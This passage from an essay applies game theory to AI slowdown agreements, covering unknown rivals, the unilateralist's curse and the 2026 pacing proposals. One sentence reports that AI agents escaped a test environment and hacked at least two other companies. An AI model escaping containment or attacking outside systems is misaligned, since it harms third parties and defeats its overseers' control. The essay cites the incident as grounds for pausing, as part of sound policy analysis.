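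If each developer has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of n, one equilibrium remains. Developers hold back if n is below the value that solves

e^(−n/7) × (1 − e^(−5n/7)) / (5n/7) = 0.6,

which is about 1.07. The first factor is the chance that there are no committed racers. The rest is the chance, for a developer right at the cutoff, that nobody else who has a choice has a higher estimate of n and races because of it. Slight doubt about the size of the field therefore reduces the largest average field in which developers hold back from 3.6 to 1.07.

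Members of an agreement can do better than this because, unlike the players in the model, they can talk to each other. The result applies more directly to developers that have never been in contact. AI restraint would become more like a stag hunt if a large enough coalition could stop everyone else, for instance by controlling the supply of chips. Each new member would then make the others more confident.

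Laboratory experiments cited by De Sinopoli and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group. The experiments used a game in which the least effort anyone made limited what the whole group achieved. Large groups settled on the lowest effort, while pairs sometimes reached the best outcome. A group could keep a good outcome as it expanded if it grew gradually and newcomers learned its history.

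### Outsiders with good intentions

An outsider does not have to be selfish or reckless to break an agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any one member can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of N people acts is

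1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 87% with twelve. The estimates are right on average, but the action happens whenever the most optimistic person judges it worthwhile.

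Under an agreement to slow down, the harmful action is going ahead with an unsafe system. If 16% of outsiders wrongly decided to proceed and half of those finished in time, q would be about 8%, and an agreement with a limit of 0.51 could hold with about six outsiders. Real developers also expect to profit from winning, so more of them would probably proceed. But developers that read the same safety research may make the same mistakes, in which case extra developers would add less risk than the formula implies.

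Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once Germany had given up on a bomb, faced such a choice in 1939, after realising that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, a German bomb project seemed likely enough to justify speaking up, and according to Bostrom et al., he set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues.

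People can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In a version where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, and four only if they estimate it to be above 1. But this requires some idea of how many others could act, which a developer with unknown rivals lacks. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each person imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if a majority would approve. People can do this without communicating if they can guess fairly well what the others think.

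Bostrom and colleagues' general rule, which they call the principle of conformity, is to act alone less readily in such situations. They also raise the objection that much of history's progress came from people who defied the majority. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects agents of every kind. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, accepting that sufficiently rational agents would allow for the curse even without talking to each other.

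The curse can also work in reverse. If an agreement needs every developer's consent, a single developer that is too pessimistic about it can block it. Leaving some developers out removes their veto but makes the agreement easy to undermine.

### Who will look for outsiders?

Members of an agreement may each hope that somebody else will pay to search for hidden projects. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Everyone receives a benefit b if at least one person pays a cost c, and everyone would rather that person were someone else. With N players, the equilibrium in which all behave alike has each volunteer with probability

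1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)),

which falls as N rises. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, proved that people volunteer at least as often when the number of players becomes more uncertain around the same average. A Poisson number of other players, with mean λ, gives a simple formula for the same probability:

ln(b/c)/λ.

If volunteering means giving up the equivalent of 40% of the benefit, a player with exactly two others volunteers 37% of the time, while a player with an uncertain number of others, averaging two, volunteers 46% of the time. The chance of being alone matters here too, because a player who is alone gets nothing unless they volunteer.

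Hillenbrand and Winter tested the theory on 438 people in Bonn, who each played once for a benefit of €10 at a cost of €4 or €5.

| Possible group sizes | Average chance of volunteering |
|---|---|
| 3 | 41% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 61% |

Both kinds of uncertainty raised volunteering significantly, but the difference between them was only weakly significant. Participants did not respond to the higher cost, and those who expected others to volunteer were more likely to do so themselves. Neither result fits the theory, in which people should leave the job to others who seem willing to do it. A later field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers also gives reason for caution. *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) found that team size had no effect on volunteering.

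The theory suggests that a government should be more willing to look for secret AI projects when it is unsure how many others are looking. It does not suggest that developers would be more willing to slow down, since one good search can inform every member but one developer's restraint achieves little if others race. Hillenbrand and Winter cite an experiment in which success required more than one contributor and uncertainty about group size reduced cooperation.

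### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies' safety policies already contain conditions about rivals. OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic commits to delay only if it has no close competitor or all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk. Neither policy names the rivals or gives their number, and each company judges for itself whether its condition is met.

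Both promises weaken as the number of rivals grows, because a larger field is more likely to include a reckless one. Just one reckless rival could be enough for OpenAI to relax its requirements, or for Anthropic to no longer be bound by its commitment to delay.

Hidden outsiders affect the two policies differently. OpenAI's exception depends on a release that OpenAI can confirm, so a secret project would not trigger it, and a company following this rule might stay careful while an outsider overtook it. Anthropic's commitment requires evidence about every competitor, so the possibility of a secret project could keep it from ever applying. A company following that rule might rush because of an outsider that did not exist.

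Companies can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition does not depend on outsiders, but Anthropic alone would decide when it had been met.

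### The pacing proposals of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not promise to slow down, and their statement does not specify a trigger, a rival, a number of developers or a level of capability. This probably made it easier for people at competing companies to sign. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's chief executive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

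Some state legislators wanted the companies to act sooner. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on leading developers to work together, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said a global pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The word "leading" doesn't specify how many developers must take part, and it excludes the obscure ones that might become unknown outsiders.

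Amodei's plan from the same month deals with rivals in stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. If the democracies went first, however, Chinese developers would be known outsiders.

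The November essay turned parts of this plan into proposals for American law, including a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14. The rule depends on what a company's own model can do, so a company could follow it without knowing how many rivals it has. But lawmakers would still have to consider outsiders when choosing the length. If the 93-day lag of the best Chinese open-weight model were a fair guide to how long catching up takes, one 90-day wait could use up nearly all of a company's lead over a developer that did not wait.

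Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The plan therefore combines talks with China and continued export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. In the condition at the start of this section, export controls would lower q for Chinese outsiders but would do less about a secret project inside a democracy.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the plan relies too little on China's cooperation. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. It wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. It would resume development only if talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race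 to superintelligence. This condition depends on the intentions of one known rival and does not cover an unknown third party that keeps developing AI while the two governments talk.

Other critics ask who should control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on a plan from the company that is winning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that when a draft of Anthropic's preferred bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

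Fudenberg and Koh also mention the worry that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Unknown outsiders make this problem harder, because a licence requirement that kept new developers out would make both the agreement safer and its members richer. Members would have a reason to exaggerate the number of outsiders when they asked for such a law or wanted an excuse to leave the agreement. An independent body that published its own estimate of λq and decided when λq had passed the limit would reduce that temptation, but it would still have to estimate the number of projects that nobody had found.
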